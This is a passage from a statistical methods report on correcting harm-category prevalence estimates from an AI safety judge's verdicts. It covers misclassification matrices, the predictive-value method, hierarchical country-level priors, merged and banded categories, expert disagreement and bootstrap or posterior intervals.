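Here s denotes the country, ω_S controls how similar the countries are in their rates of correct verdicts, and ω_R controls how similar they are in the division of their errors. The estimates for a country with many labelled deaths mostly reflect its own rates, while those for a country with few stay close to the common matrix.

### The evidence from verbal autopsy

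The data came from 570 deaths of newborns in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mali, Mozambique and Sierra Leone. Tissue samples provided the reference cause, and the researchers grouped all causes into five categories. Three quarters of the cells contained six deaths or fewer, and 32% were empty. Many of the cells were empty because InSilicoVA never gave the verdict "congenital malformation", and the cells for that verdict make up a fifth of the total.

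Pramanik and colleagues plotted the odds between wrong verdicts, which looked fairly constant across true causes. The fitted ω averaged between 75 and 400 imaginary cases, depending on the version of the model, while no cell contained more than 57 real cases. The data therefore strongly supported the simple model for this algorithm. The preferences clearly pulled towards "prematurity" and away from "congenital malformation" and "other".

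The countries differed much more than the simple model implies. ω_S was about 12 and ω_R about 5, both small next to the largest cells. Separate matrices for each country came closer to the observed error rates than one common matrix for 73% of the combinations of cause and verdict. This is weak evidence by itself, because a more flexible model usually fits the data it was built from more closely. In tests that left out one country at a time and predicted its rates, the two versions gave similar point estimates, and separate matrices gave better intervals for only 55% of combinations.

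The simulations used five causes and six countries with 50 deaths each, repeated 50 times. When all countries shared the same error rates, separate matrices did about as well as a common one. When the rates of correct verdicts and the division of errors both varied by country, the most flexible version clearly did best. But Pramanik and colleagues generated the data from their own model, with parameters taken from the fit. The simulations do not show what happens when the odds are far from constant, or how much the model improves on plain counts.

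*Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to three algorithms' classifications of 1,379 deaths of newborns and 1,080 deaths of older children. Separate matrices for each country reduced the average distance from the observed rates by 34 to 38% for newborns and 13 to 24% for older children. For newborns, EAVA tended to assign deaths to pneumonia, InSilicoVA to prematurity, and InterVA to both prematurity and complications during birth. The share of deaths from sepsis and related infections that EAVA identified correctly ranged from 6% in South Africa to 31% in Kenya, so a common matrix can be very inaccurate for a single population.

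### The 2026 software

*VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) presents an R package that uses these matrices to correct cause-of-death shares. Users do not need the labelled deaths, because the package stores the estimated matrices and their uncertainty as Dirichlet priors. For a country or cause without labelled deaths, the model predicts the missing error rates from the common matrix and widens the uncertainty according to how much the known countries differ. Users can also supply their own error matrices, so the package can correct the counts of any classifier, including an AI judge.

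To handle sparse data, the package's default settings sort causes into six broad groups for newborns and nine for older children. They leave the category "other" uncorrected. They also leave out any verdict whose probability varies by less than 0.1 between true causes, because such a verdict gives little information about the true cause and makes the equations unstable.

A further option deals with negative shares by mixing M with the identity matrix I, which represents a perfect judge:

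M_λ = λI + (1 − λ)M

The mixing continues until all corrected shares are positive, which requires λ of about 0.16 in the earlier example with two false verdicts among 360 benign outputs. The rare harm's corrected share is then just above zero, close to what clipping would give. But the mixing also reduces every other error rate in the matrix by 16%, so one poorly measured cell weakens the correction for all categories. Constrained least squares avoids this side effect.

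### Constant odds in harm categories

Nobody seems to have published a test of constant odds on an AI judge's harm verdicts. The assumption is plausible when a judge overlooks a harm, because it will often fall back on "benign" whatever the harm is. It is much less plausible for categories with similar definitions. A judge that fails to recognise harassment may well label it "hate", but there is no reason to expect that label when it fails to recognise self-harm.

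The matrix in the running example breaks the rule in this way. The odds of a "benign" verdict against a "hate" verdict are 0.15 to 0.25 when the true category is harassment, and 0.20 to 0 when it is self-harm. Fitting the simple model to the average counts from 400 random labels gives preferences of 27% for benign, 39% for harassment, 25% for hate and 9% for self-harm. In the fitted matrix, the judge labels 16% of harassment as hate, when the true rate is 25%, and 6% of harassment as self-harm, when the true rate is 0%.

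These errors cancel if the outputs have the same mix of categories as the random sample, because the maximum likelihood fit reproduces the sample's verdict shares exactly. They matter when the mix changes. The next table uses the fitted matrix to correct the raw shares of the second model, which has 12% hate.

| Category | True share | Raw share | Corrected with the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
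| Benign | 80 | 79.4 | 79.7 |
| Harassment | 4 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Hate | 12 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The simple model, although wrong, still removes most of the error in the harassment and hate shares. It also lowers the standard error for hate from 5.0 points to roughly 3.8, because fewer parameters depend on the 12 labelled cases of hate, and the 0.6-point bias is small in comparison. For self-harm the simple model is a poor choice, because the raw share happened to be right, the full matrix has a standard error of only 0.9 points, and the 0.6-point bias would remain however many labels the developers collected.

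Developers can test the assumption with the same labels. In the sample of 650 outputs used earlier for inversion, the judge mislabeled 15 harassment outputs as "benign" and 25 as "hate", while it mislabeled 10 self-harm outputs as "benign" and none as "hate". If the odds were equal for both categories, self-harm errors would split this one-sidedly only about three times in 10,000. But with 400 random labels, the splits would be about 3 to 5 for harassment and 2 to 0 for self-harm, and a difference like that would occur by chance 22% of the time. When developers have so few labels that they need the simple model, this test usually can't reject it.

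It is therefore better to use the category definitions to decide which confusions to estimate separately. Developers can estimate the confusion between harassment and hate separately in each direction, and use common preferences for the remaining errors. In the example, this takes nine parameters instead of seven.

### Merging, bands and pooling

Developers can also reduce the number of error rates they need to estimate by merging rare categories, treating some errors as impossible, or using one matrix for several AI models. The table compares these options for 13 categories.

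| Approach | Free error rates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 156 | none about the pattern of errors |
| Accuracies and preferences | 25 | constant odds between wrong verdicts |
| Merging 13 categories into 7 | 42 | a stable mix within each merged category |
| Banded matrix | 24 | errors only between adjacent categories |
| One matrix for several models | 156 in total | the same error rates for every model |

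Merging rare categories, as Lee and colleagues suggest, averages their columns, weighted by how common each category is, so the merged column changes when their mix changes. In the running example, the ratio of hate to self-harm is three to two, but in the second model it is three to one. Inverting the old merged matrix then gives 14.7% for the merged category instead of 16%, and 5.6% for harassment instead of 4%. Merging works best for categories that rise and fall together.

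With the predictive-value method, merging two true categories before the calculation gives the same estimate as adding their separate estimates afterwards, because their predictive values add. Developers can therefore estimate every category first and then decide which ones are too imprecise to publish separately. Merging verdicts, however, discards information about which outputs are likely to be harmful.

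If a judge assigns six ordered grades and only confuses neighbouring ones, a banded matrix needs 10 free error rates instead of 30. For unordered harms, the definitions can still rule out some errors. In the running example, assuming that the judge never confuses self-harm with harassment or hate removes four of the 12 rates. Developers should not assume zeros in the benign column, because treating a 0.2% error rate as zero can raise the estimate for a harm from 0.3% to 0.53%, as the earlier table showed.

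Pooling labels from several AI models fills more cells, but Fiedler's results on biology questions show that one judge can make very different errors on two models. The hierarchical version offers a compromise. Suppose the judge recognises 60% of hate on average across earlier models, and gets 9 of 12 cases right for a new one. With ω_S = 12, as in the six countries, the estimate for the new model is

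(0.5 + 24 × 0.60 + 9) / (25 + 12) = 65%

This estimate lies between the average of 60% and the observed 75%. If experts had labelled 100 cases and the judge had got 75 right, the estimate would be 72%. The compromise needs a reasonable value of ω_S, and two or three models provide very little information about how much models differ. The approach suits a judge that has already assessed a dozen models much better.

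Structured matrices are worth considering mainly when the labels come from other models' outputs and developers must use inversion. When developers have labels on the current outputs, they can use the predictive-value method, which doesn't require assumptions about the pattern of errors.

### What the data cannot identify

Priors and structural assumptions matter most where labels are missing. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) studies the extreme case, in which there are verdicts but no reference labels. With K categories, there are K(K − 1) unknown error rates and K − 1 unknown prevalences, or K² − 1 unknowns in total, but the verdict shares supply only K − 1 independent numbers. For example, four categories give 15 unknowns and only three independent numbers from which to estimate them.

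Many combinations of M and p therefore fit the verdicts equally well, and some differ only in how the true categories are labelled. Swapping "hate" and "harassment" in the list of true categories, along with their columns in M, leaves the verdict shares unchanged. Four categories allow 24 such arrangements. Swartz and colleagues rule out the absurd ones with constraints, such as requiring each true category to receive its own verdict more often than any other. With two categories, flat priors and no constraint, the expected prevalence is exactly 50% whatever the verdicts are.

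The other ambiguity remains even with the constraints. In the running example, the raw shares of 87.85, 5.70, 3.95 and 2.50% are consistent with the true prevalences and matrix. They are equally consistent with a perfect judge and prevalences equal to the raw shares. They would also be consistent with a collection that contains no hate, if the judge wrongly labelled 2.9% of benign outputs as hate and another 2.9% as harassment. More verdicts cannot show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same shares.

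For this reason, Swartz and colleagues warn against flat Dirichlet priors on the error rates. They tested several priors on 1,000 artificial verdicts in six categories, with a classifier that was right half the time. The first category had a true share of 20%.

| Prior for the error rates | Estimated share | Posterior standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 15% | 10 |
| Correct on average, worth 10 cases per category | 19% | 9 |
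| Correct on average, worth 40 cases per category | 20% | 7 |

Even with a good prior, the standard deviation was at least a third of the estimate. The choice of constraint mattered less than the prior. Of the four constraints compared, only the strictest, which applies to ordered categories, visibly changed the results.

An empty column creates the same ambiguity for a single category. Suppose the judge gives a rare verdict to 0.42% of outputs, and experts have shown that the verdict is false for 0.18% of outputs. The remaining 0.24% equals the category's prevalence multiplied by the rate at which the judge recognises it. If that rate is 80%, the prevalence is 0.3%, and if it is 40%, the prevalence is 0.6%. The accuracy-and-preference model can estimate the preferences from other columns, but if nobody has labelled the category in any population, the estimate of its accuracy comes entirely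 from the prior. Developers who publish a prevalence estimate for such a category should show how it changes with the assumed recognition rate, or report only the 0.24% of outputs in which the judge correctly detects the category.

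## Separating categories that the judge confuses

If a judge labels a hateful output "benign", the total count of harmful outputs is too low. If it labels the output "harassment", the total is right but the split between hate and harassment is wrong. These errors need different remedies, so it helps to know how common each one is.

### Which harms classifiers confuse

Few publications count errors by category. None seems to compare an AI judge's labels with expert labels in a table that also includes a benign category, and the available figures each cover only part of the matrix.

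In *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, Fetouh, Labib and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to sort Arabic chatbot prompts into seven kinds of harm. It classified 89.7% of 2,405 prompts correctly and most often confused harm to others with self-harm. Both categories involve weapons and injuries, and they differ mainly in who gets hurt. The error rates on new text are probably higher, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the final version of the classifier, and accuracy on blind tests for the competition's two subtasks was only 79% and 77%.

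In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested their safety model SafeAtlas Guard-8B on 3,900 items from 15 harm categories. It chose the right category for 76.7% of them, compared with 73.3% for GPT-5.4. The weakest category was false beliefs, with 60 of 114 correct. A pipeline of other models assigned the reference categories, but people who checked 4,500 items from the dataset found 94.3% of the categories correct.

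Neither of these error tables includes harmless items. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B and several smaller models on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. When the models misclassified a harmful prompt, they usually labelled it safe rather than as another harm. But they often labelled harmful advice as the illicit act it described, and the strongest models confused violent and nonviolent crime in both directions. The reference labels were converted from other benchmarks' categories, and nobody checked the conversion against human judgement.

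*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares an AI judge with human labels for a single harm, hate, on 7,838 samples. The judge matched the human labels on 86.4% of them, and most of its errors were false positives.

| Truth | Verdict | Errors | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | Self-harm | 28 of 433 | 6.5% | Fetouh and colleagues |
| Self-harm | Harm to others | 27 of 389 | 6.9% | Fetouh and colleagues |
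| Bullying | Harassment | 12 of 217 | 5.5% | Fetouh and colleagues |
| Harassment | Bullying | 14 of 322 | 4.3% | Fetouh and colleagues |
| Bullying | Hate speech | 7 of 217 | 3.2% | Fetouh and colleagues |
| Unfair content | Toxic content | 26 of 405 | 6.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| False beliefs | Unfair content | 14 of 114 | 12.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Any harm | Safe | 1,520 of 5,761 | 26.4% | da Cruz Filho and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 8B |
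| Safe | Any harm | 29 of 600 | 4.8% | da Cruz Filho and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 8B |
| Hate | Not hate | 270 of about 3,640 | 7% | *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* |
| Not hate | Hate | 748 of about 4,200 | 18% | *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* |

Studies of other taxonomies also find both kinds of error. In *HINTBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find and classify AI agents' mistakes. Both missed more than 48% of factual and procedural violations, and they misclassified about 16% of procedural violations as goal violations. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checked a classifier of security incidents against 1,200 human labels. The classifier confused attacks on the databases from which language models retrieve text, a narrow category, with the neighbouring category of data poisoning.

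Figures for harassment and hate are especially scarce because Llama Guard 3 and the MLCommons taxonomy have no harassment category. To compare definitions, *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had to assemble a harassment category from parts of three others, including hate.

In the running example, the judge labels 25% of harassment as hate and 30% of hate as harassment. In the table, no rate of confusion between two harms exceeds 12.3%, so the example is a severe case.

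### Why the total is easier to estimate than the split

Let S be the combined share of harassment and hate, and D the share of harassment minus the share of hate. The contribution of the two harms to the raw share of any verdict a is then

M(a, harassment) p(harassment) + M(a, hate) p(hate) = ½ [M(a, harassment) + M(a, hate)] S + ½ [M(a, harassment) − M(a, hate)] D

The raw shares depend on D only through the difference between the two columns of M. If that difference is small, even a large change in D hardly affects the raw shares, so inversion recovers D by multiplying small changes in them by a large number. That number doubles when the difference between the columns halves, and it grows without limit as the columns become identical. The estimate of S stays stable throughout.

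The condition number measures how strongly a matrix can magnify errors:

κ(M) = ‖M‖ × ‖M⁻¹‖

Here ‖M‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. Each column of M sums to one, so ‖M‖ is 1 and κ is the largest such sum in the inverse, which is 3.2 in the running example. If the errors in the raw shares total one percentage point, ignoring their signs, the errors in the corrected shares can total as much as about 3.2 points. For instance, moving half a point from the "hate" verdicts to the "harassment" verdicts raises the harassment estimate by 1.6 points and lowers the hate estimate by 1.5.

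The next table shows what happens as both columns move towards their average while the rest of M stays unchanged. The standard errors are in percentage points, for 400 random labels and a very large number of judged outputs.

| Difference between the columns | κ | Harassment | Hate | Correlation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the running example | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.89 | 1.1 |
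| Half as large | 6.4 | 4.9 | 4.6 | −0.97 | 1.1 |
| A quarter as large | 12.7 | 9.7 | 9.4 | −0.99 | 1.1 |

In the first row, the true difference between harassment and hate is 2 points, and its estimate has a standard error of 4.5 points. The correction therefore cannot be used to tell which of the two is more common, but the estimated total for both is 8%, with a standard error of 1.1 points.

The problem almost disappears when the judge confuses the two categories less often. If it recognised 80% of harassment and 85% of hate, and mislabelled 5% of each as the other, κ would be 1.5. The standard errors would be 1.1 and 0.7 points, with a correlation of −0.26.

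The condition number depends only on M, not on how many outputs the experts labelled or how common each category is. It is useful for comparing two judges or two versions of a taxonomy before anyone collects labels. Once there are labels, the standard errors and correlations are more informative.

### Predictive values for the same pair

The predictive-value method does not have to solve for D. With expert labels on 400 randomly sampled outputs, its standard errors are 0.87 points for harassment and 0.71 for hate. The two estimates have a correlation of −0.42, and their total has a standard error of 0.86. If the judge could not distinguish the two harms at all, the standard errors would be 0.87 for harassment and 0.76 for hate. The experts' labels would then determine how the harmful outputs divide between the two categories, and the judge's verdicts would still help to separate both harms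 from benign outputs.

This works only while the labels come from the outputs to be measured. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two harms among outputs with verdict a is

V(harassment, a) / V(hate, a) = [M(a, harassment) / M(a, hate)] × [p(harassment) / p(hate)]

If the two columns of M are identical, the first factor on the right is one, and the items given each verdict have the same ratio of harassment to hate as the old validation sample. The predictive-value method would then split any new total into five parts harassment and three parts hate, even for a second model that produced three times as much hate as harassment. Its usual standard error would stay small because it does not account for a change in the ratio. Inversion would also fail, but its very large standard errors would reveal the problem.

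### Merging before or after the correction

The combined count of harassment and hate is easier to estimate than the separate counts, so developers may publish the two as one category. They can merge them before inverting the matrix or add the two estimates afterwards.

Merging first means combining both the true categories and the verdicts, which leaves a matrix with three rows and three columns. The merged column, a weighted average of the old ones, stays the same for every mix of the two harms only if

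M(a, harassment) = M(a, hate) for every verdict a outside the merged group

Confusion between harassment and hate does not matter, because those errors stay inside the merged category. The judge never labels either harm as self-harm, so that verdict meets the condition. The benign verdict does not, because the judge gives it to 15% of harassment but only 10% of hate. When harassment and hate make up 5% and 3% of outputs, the judge labels 13.1% of the merged category as benign. In the second model, where they make up 4% and 12%, it labels 11.3% as benign.

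The following results are for the second model, corrected with 400 random labels from the first.

| Order | Estimated total | True total | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge before inverting | 16.4% | 16% | 1.4 |
| Invert, then add | 16.0% | 16% | 1.6 |

Merging the categories first introduces a small bias but lowers the standard error, so with 400 labels it is slightly more accurate overall. Above about 1,250 labels, adding the estimates afterwards is more accurate, because the bias does not shrink as the sample grows. The bias can also be much larger, as when the judge labels 30% of harassment and 5% of hate as benign and merging first gives 18% instead of 16%.

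A random sample of 400 outputs contains about 20 cases of harassment and 12 of hate, so the judge would label about three harassment cases and one hate case as benign. These counts are too small to show whether the condition holds. Adding the estimates afterwards doesn't require the condition and is the better default, unless the two columns are so similar that the matrix can't be inverted reliably.

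### Correcting in two stages

Another approach is to estimate the total share of harm first and then divide it among the types. This adds no information by itself. If both stages use the same labels and the full matrix, the result is again M⁻¹q, with the same uncertainty about the split. If the first stage uses the two-category formula with the old sensitivity, a change in the mix of harms also biases the total. For the second model, the formula gives 20.4% harm instead of 20%.

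Two stages are useful when they rely on different labels. Experts can label a fresh sample of outputs that the judge called harassment or hate, which shows directly how much of each harm the judge has found. The old labels then serve only to estimate how much it missed:

p(b) = (share of all outputs that are truly b and have a harmful verdict) / [1 − M(benign, b)]

The judge gives the verdict "harassment" or "hate" to 16.6% of the second model's outputs. Suppose experts label 100 of these. On average, 65 are truly hateful, so hateful outputs with either verdict make up 0.65 × 16.6% = 10.8% of all outputs. In the old labels, the judge gave one of these verdicts to 90% of hate, so the true share of hate is 10.8% / 0.90 = 12%. For harassment, the same steps give 3.4% / 0.85 = 4%.

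| Labels and method | Standard error, harassment (points) | Standard error, hate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 old random labels, inversion | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 new random labels, without the judge | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 new labels on the two verdicts, with old rates of missed harm | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The calculation doesn't use the rates at which the judge confuses the two harms, because the experts have already separated them in the new outputs. It assumes that the judge still misses the same proportion of each harm, and a change in the proportion it detects changes the estimate by the same factor. If the judge now detected only 80% of hate, the estimate would be 10.7% instead of 12%. The calculation also assumes that the judge never labels either harm "self-harm". If it sometimes does, the fresh sample must also include outputs with that verdict.

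### Blocks for related harms

When the table is sparse, developers often have to assume some structure in M. The accuracy-and-preference model of Pramanik and colleagues does not suit related harms, because it requires the odds between any two wrong verdicts to be the same whatever the true category.

The Arabic prompts allow a rough test of this. The classifier labelled 28 prompts about harm to others as self-harm and 18 each as bullying, fraud and harassment. (One passage in the paper gives the errors of 18 in the opposite direction, but only this direction fits the published precision and recall.) It also labelled 12 bullying prompts as harassment and 14 harassment prompts as bullying. If self-harm labels outnumbered these errors by the same ratio of 28 to 18, it would have labelled about 19 bullying prompts and 22 harassment prompts as self-harm. But its precision on self-harm implies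 that it mislabelled at most nine prompts as self-harm from all categories other than harm to others combined.

With a block structure, we estimate confusions separately within groups of related harms and simplify the rest. Suppose a taxonomy has a benign category and 12 harms in six pairs. Each harm has a rate of correct verdicts and a rate of confusion with its partner, and the remaining cases get the verdict "benign". This takes 24 rates for the harms and 12 for the benign column, or 36 in total, instead of the 156 in a full matrix. Allowing the remaining cases to get other verdicts too, according to a shared set of preferences, adds 12 parameters, for a total of 48.

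Blocks also allow developers to correct one pair at a time. They first subtract the false verdicts on benign outputs, which leaves r(a) = q(a) − M(a, benign) p(benign). In the running example, this is 5.70 − 1.80 = 3.90% for the verdict "harassment" and 3.95 − 0.90 = 3.05% for "hate". The two equations that remain give

p(hate) = [M(harassment, harassment) r(hate) − M(hate, harassment) r(harassment)] / Δ

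Δ = M(harassment, harassment) M(hate, hate) − M(harassment, hate) M(hate, harassment)

With the figures from the example, Δ is 0.60 × 0.60 − 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.285, and the share of hate is (0.60 × 3.05 − 0.25 × 3.90) / 0.285 = 3.0%. If the judge can barely separate the pair, Δ is close to zero and the split is unreliable, but this hardly affects the estimates for harms in other blocks.

The category definitions suggest where to draw the blocks, but the blocks should be checked against the validation table. In the Arabic data, a block that groups harm to others with self-harm would contain 27 of the 39 errors on self-harm, but only 28 of the 84 errors on harm to others. Setting all confusion outside the block to zero would therefore misrepresent harm to others, so that category needs the version with common preferences.

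### Bands for ordered severity

If the categories are levels of severity and the judge is never off by more than one level, a banded matrix can reduce the number of free rates for five levels from 20 to eight. Wang and colleagues had five people assign 600 items to five levels of risk and took the most common choice as the reference. SafeAtlas Guard-8B chose the same level for 59.8% of items and was at most one level off for 91.7%, so the other 8.3% violated the assumption.

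About four fifths of the judge's errors were between neighbouring levels, and the rest were between levels further apart. A matrix that allows only errors between neighbouring levels would put these larger errors in the wrong cells. Allowing errors of up to two levels requires 14 rates, compared with 20 for the full matrix.

The order of the categories also allows assumptions about their prevalences. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* builds on the observation that the shares of ordered categories tend to change smoothly from one to the next. A set of book reviews may well have 20, 10, 5, 20 and 45% of its ratings at one to five stars, but it is unlikely to have 2, 47, 2, 47 and 2%. The paper's methods penalise estimates that jump up and down like this, and they outperformed existing methods on product reviews and telescope data. Physicists developed similar techniques,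 which they call unfolding, to reconstruct a distribution from blurred measurements.

One such penalty is

Σₖ [p(k − 1) − 2p(k) + p(k + 1)]²

It equals 0.05 for the first set of ratings and 2.4 for the second. In a harm taxonomy, the penalty should apply only to the levels of harm. If 90% of outputs are benign and 4% have the mildest level of harm, the drop between them is real, and smoothing it would count some benign outputs as mildly harmful.

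### When experts disagree about the category

Some confusion in the table comes from the reference labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) inspected a subset of its safety classifier's apparent errors and traced a substantial share to labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong. M counts such cases as judge errors. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure resolves their disagreements, and leave modeling disagreement to future work.

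The procedure can affect the result as much as the judge does. Suppose all experts agree that 3.5% of outputs are harassment and 2% are hate, and they disagree on another 2.5%. Three experts vote on each output. In four fifths of the disputed cases, two of them choose harassment, and in the rest only one does. The disputed cases don't include outputs that clearly contain both harms, which a priority rule can settle.

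| Treatment of disputed outputs | Harassment | Hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of votes | 5.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Majority vote | 5.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| An adjudicator who chooses hate in doubtful cases | 3.5% | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Left out | 3.6% | 2.1% | 5.6% |

Excluding disputed outputs is the worst choice for counting, because it also lowers the total. It is common in datasets for testing classifiers, where it matters less. For example, *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) excluded posts without a majority label from two collections of hate speech. *Aegis2.0* (2025) keeps such items and breaks ties between harm categories at random. This preserves more of the total but makes the judge look less accurate, because no judge can predict a random choice.

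Adjudication suits cases where the definitions determine the category and one of the experts overlooked something. The adjudicator should not see the judge's verdict. The rule for doubtful cases should be in writing, because otherwise a new adjudicator could change the published split even if the outputs stayed the same.

If the definitions don't settle which category an output belongs to, the share of expert votes is a better target. An output with two votes for harassment and one for hate counts as two thirds harassment and one third hate. In the predictive-value method, V(b, a) becomes the average share of votes for category b among labelled outputs with verdict a, and p = Vq still holds.

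For a given number of labels, it is most precise to ask one randomly chosen expert about each output. Let B be the variance of the vote shares between outputs, W the variance of single votes on the same output, m the number of experts per output and L the total number of labels. The experts then cover L/m outputs, and the average has the variance

(B + W/m) / (L/m) = (mB + W) / L

This is smallest when m is one. But single votes don't show how much the experts disagree, so two or more experts should vote on each item in part of the sample. Several experts should also share the work, since one expert's habits would not average out.

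Inversion is less suited to vote shares. A disputed output adds part of its weight to both the harassment and the hate column, and the judge's verdict on it is the same in both, so the columns become more alike. In the example, disputed outputs make up 30% of the harassment column's weight and a third of the hate column's. Even a judge that labelled every clear case correctly and split the disputed ones evenly between the two categories would have correct rates of only 85% for harassment and 83% for hate. M would also change whenever the share of disputed outputs in either category changed.

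### Rewriting the definitions

When experts often disagree, the best remedy may be a clearer boundary between categories. da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that harmful advice was difficult for every model they tested, from a small network to Llama Guard 3 8B, and attributed this to the category itself. They recommend limiting it to specialised advice, such as medical or legal, and classifying advice on how to commit an act under that act's category. For violent and nonviolent crime, they suggest more precise instructions for annotators rather than a new category.

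The boundary between harmful and benign needs the same attention. In *Aegis2.0*, 3,840 of 29,048 examples have "needs caution" as their majority label. The permissive version of the developers' model treats all of them as safe, so this decision determines whether 13% of the examples count as harmful or safe.

New definitions do not reliably make a judge more accurate. Paschalides and colleagues prompted models with and without each dataset's own definition of hate speech. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts. Agreement with the human labels improved significantly in 29% of the comparisons and worsened significantly in just as many. Breaking the definition into separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, helped in 20% of comparisons and hurt in about 37%.

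The direction of the change also depends on the judge. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), a definition made Llama-3 label more harmless texts as hate and miss fewer hateful ones, but made Mistral label fewer harmless texts as hate. Developers therefore cannot use a general rule to adjust the old matrix. After any change to the definitions, experts and the judge must both relabel the validation sample, and developers must estimate M or V from the new pairs of labels.

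Relabelling also keeps the published series comparable. If the experts label one random sample under both the old and the new definitions, the difference between the two sets of shares shows how much of a jump in the statistics comes from the definitions. The experts can save later work by recording the facts behind each label, such as whether a text insults a person or refers to a protected characteristic. If the boundary between harassment and hate changes later, a new rule for combining these facts may be enough to update the expert labels, though the judge's verdicts and the matrix would still have to be redone.

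## Stating uncertainty and checking the result

A large number of verdicts can make a biased figure look precise. With 10,000 verdicts, the raw share of hate in the running example is 3.95%, and its 95% interval of 3.6 to 4.3% excludes the true 3%. With a million verdicts, the interval is only 3.91 to 3.99%. Pramanik and colleagues warn of the same problem in verbal autopsies, where a growing database makes the uncorrected shares more precise but no less biased. A valid interval also has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

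### Resampling labels and verdicts together

The covariance formulas suit the plain versions of both methods, but not estimates that developers have constrained or merged. The bootstrap handles these as well. It draws many new datasets from the existing data and repeats the analysis on each one:

1. Draw a new validation sample of the same size, with replacement, following the original design. For a random sample, draw from all the labelled outputs. For a sample drawn by verdict or by true category, draw separately within each group.
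2. Draw new verdicts for the other judged outputs in the same way. If the validation sample is part of the judged collection, add its redrawn verdicts to the count.
3. Repeat every step of the analysis, including weights, constraints and merging.
4. Save the whole list of shares. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the values for each category form its interval.

The third step includes rules that depend on the data. If developers merge any category with fewer than five cases, they must reapply that rule in each round, because another sample could have led to different mergers.

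The bootstrap should draw related outputs together, for example by drawing whole conversations when several outputs come from the same one. Fiedler draws test questions in pairs when two models have answered the same ones. Developers who only want the shares among the outputs already judged can keep the verdict counts fixed and skip the second step.

### Why an empty cell makes the interval too narrow

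The bootstrap can only draw combinations that occur in the data. If the experts found no benign output among those the judge assigned to a certain harm category, no bootstrap round will contain one, so the estimated rate of that error is zero every time.

In the earlier example, a harm makes up 0.3% of outputs and the judge recognises it 80% of the time. In about half of all samples, the judge doesn't assign any benign output to that category, and the correction gives 0.53%. With 10,000 judged outputs, the bootstrap interval then runs from 0.37% to 0.68%, which excludes the true share of 0.3%.

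Posterior draws avoid this problem because they give an empty cell a small positive rate that varies between rounds. In each round, one draws column b of M from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters n(a, b) + α(a), the observed counts plus the pseudo-counts, and then solves for the shares as usual. For the predictive-value method, one draws the predictive values for each verdict in the same way. The table's figures are based on four possible verdicts, with the 80% and the benign share taken as known and negative shares set to zero.

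| Method | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.53% | 0.37–0.68% |
| Posterior draws, half a case added per cell | 0.43% | 0–0.64% |
| Posterior draws, one case added per cell | 0.30% | 0–0.60% |

Both posterior intervals contain the true share, and their upper limits are similar. But the median depends heavily on the pseudo-counts, so developers should state which ones they used.

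### Intervals and rankings for the whole list

A 95% interval for one category misses the true value in 5% of samples. In a table with 13 categories, the chance that at least one interval misses would be 49% if the errors were independent. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all 13 contain their true values in 95% of samples.

The simplest way to make the intervals for all categories hold at once with at least 95% confidence is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of categories. The usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors then rises to 2.50 with four categories and 2.89 with 13. For hate, estimated with predictive values from 400 random labels, the interval widens from 1.6–4.4% to 1.2–4.8%.

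The saved bootstrap rounds usually give a slightly smaller multiplier because they reflect the correlations between the category estimates. For each round, one divides each category's absolute deviation from its original estimate by that category's standard error and keeps the largest result. The multiplier is the 95th percentile of these maxima.

A ranking needs the covariance, because it depends on the difference between two estimates:

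Var(p̂₁ − p̂₂) = Var(p̂₁) + Var(p̂₂) − 2 Cov(p̂₁, p̂₂)

In the same sample, the estimate for harassment has a standard error of 0.87 points and the estimate for hate 0.71. Their errors have a correlation of −0.42, so the standard error of their difference is 1.33 points, compared with 1.12 if the errors were independent. Since the true difference is 2 points, about 7% of samples would put hate above harassment, compared with 4% under independence. With matrix inversion and the same labels, about a third of samples would reverse the order.

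For a longer list, developers can rank the categories in every round and publish each category's range of ranks. A category that ranks anywhere from second to seventh should not appear in a headline as the second most common harm.

### Checks on the correction

Developers should first check the unconstrained estimates for shares below zero or above 100%. Such shares are a sign that the judge's measured error rates may no longer apply, and constraining the estimates hides it. Developers should also record how many bootstrap rounds needed a constraint.

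The next check is the condition number of M, which is 3.2 in the running example. Computing it in each bootstrap round shows whether a few different labels could have made the matrix nearly singular. With two categories, Youden's J serves the same purpose. For one model's biology answers, Fiedler estimated a J of 0.09 with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so the data could not rule out that the judge did no better than chance. Inversion with separate error rates for each model then gave a range of −64 to +53 percentage points for the difference in accuracy between the two models, when the true difference was 4.8 points.

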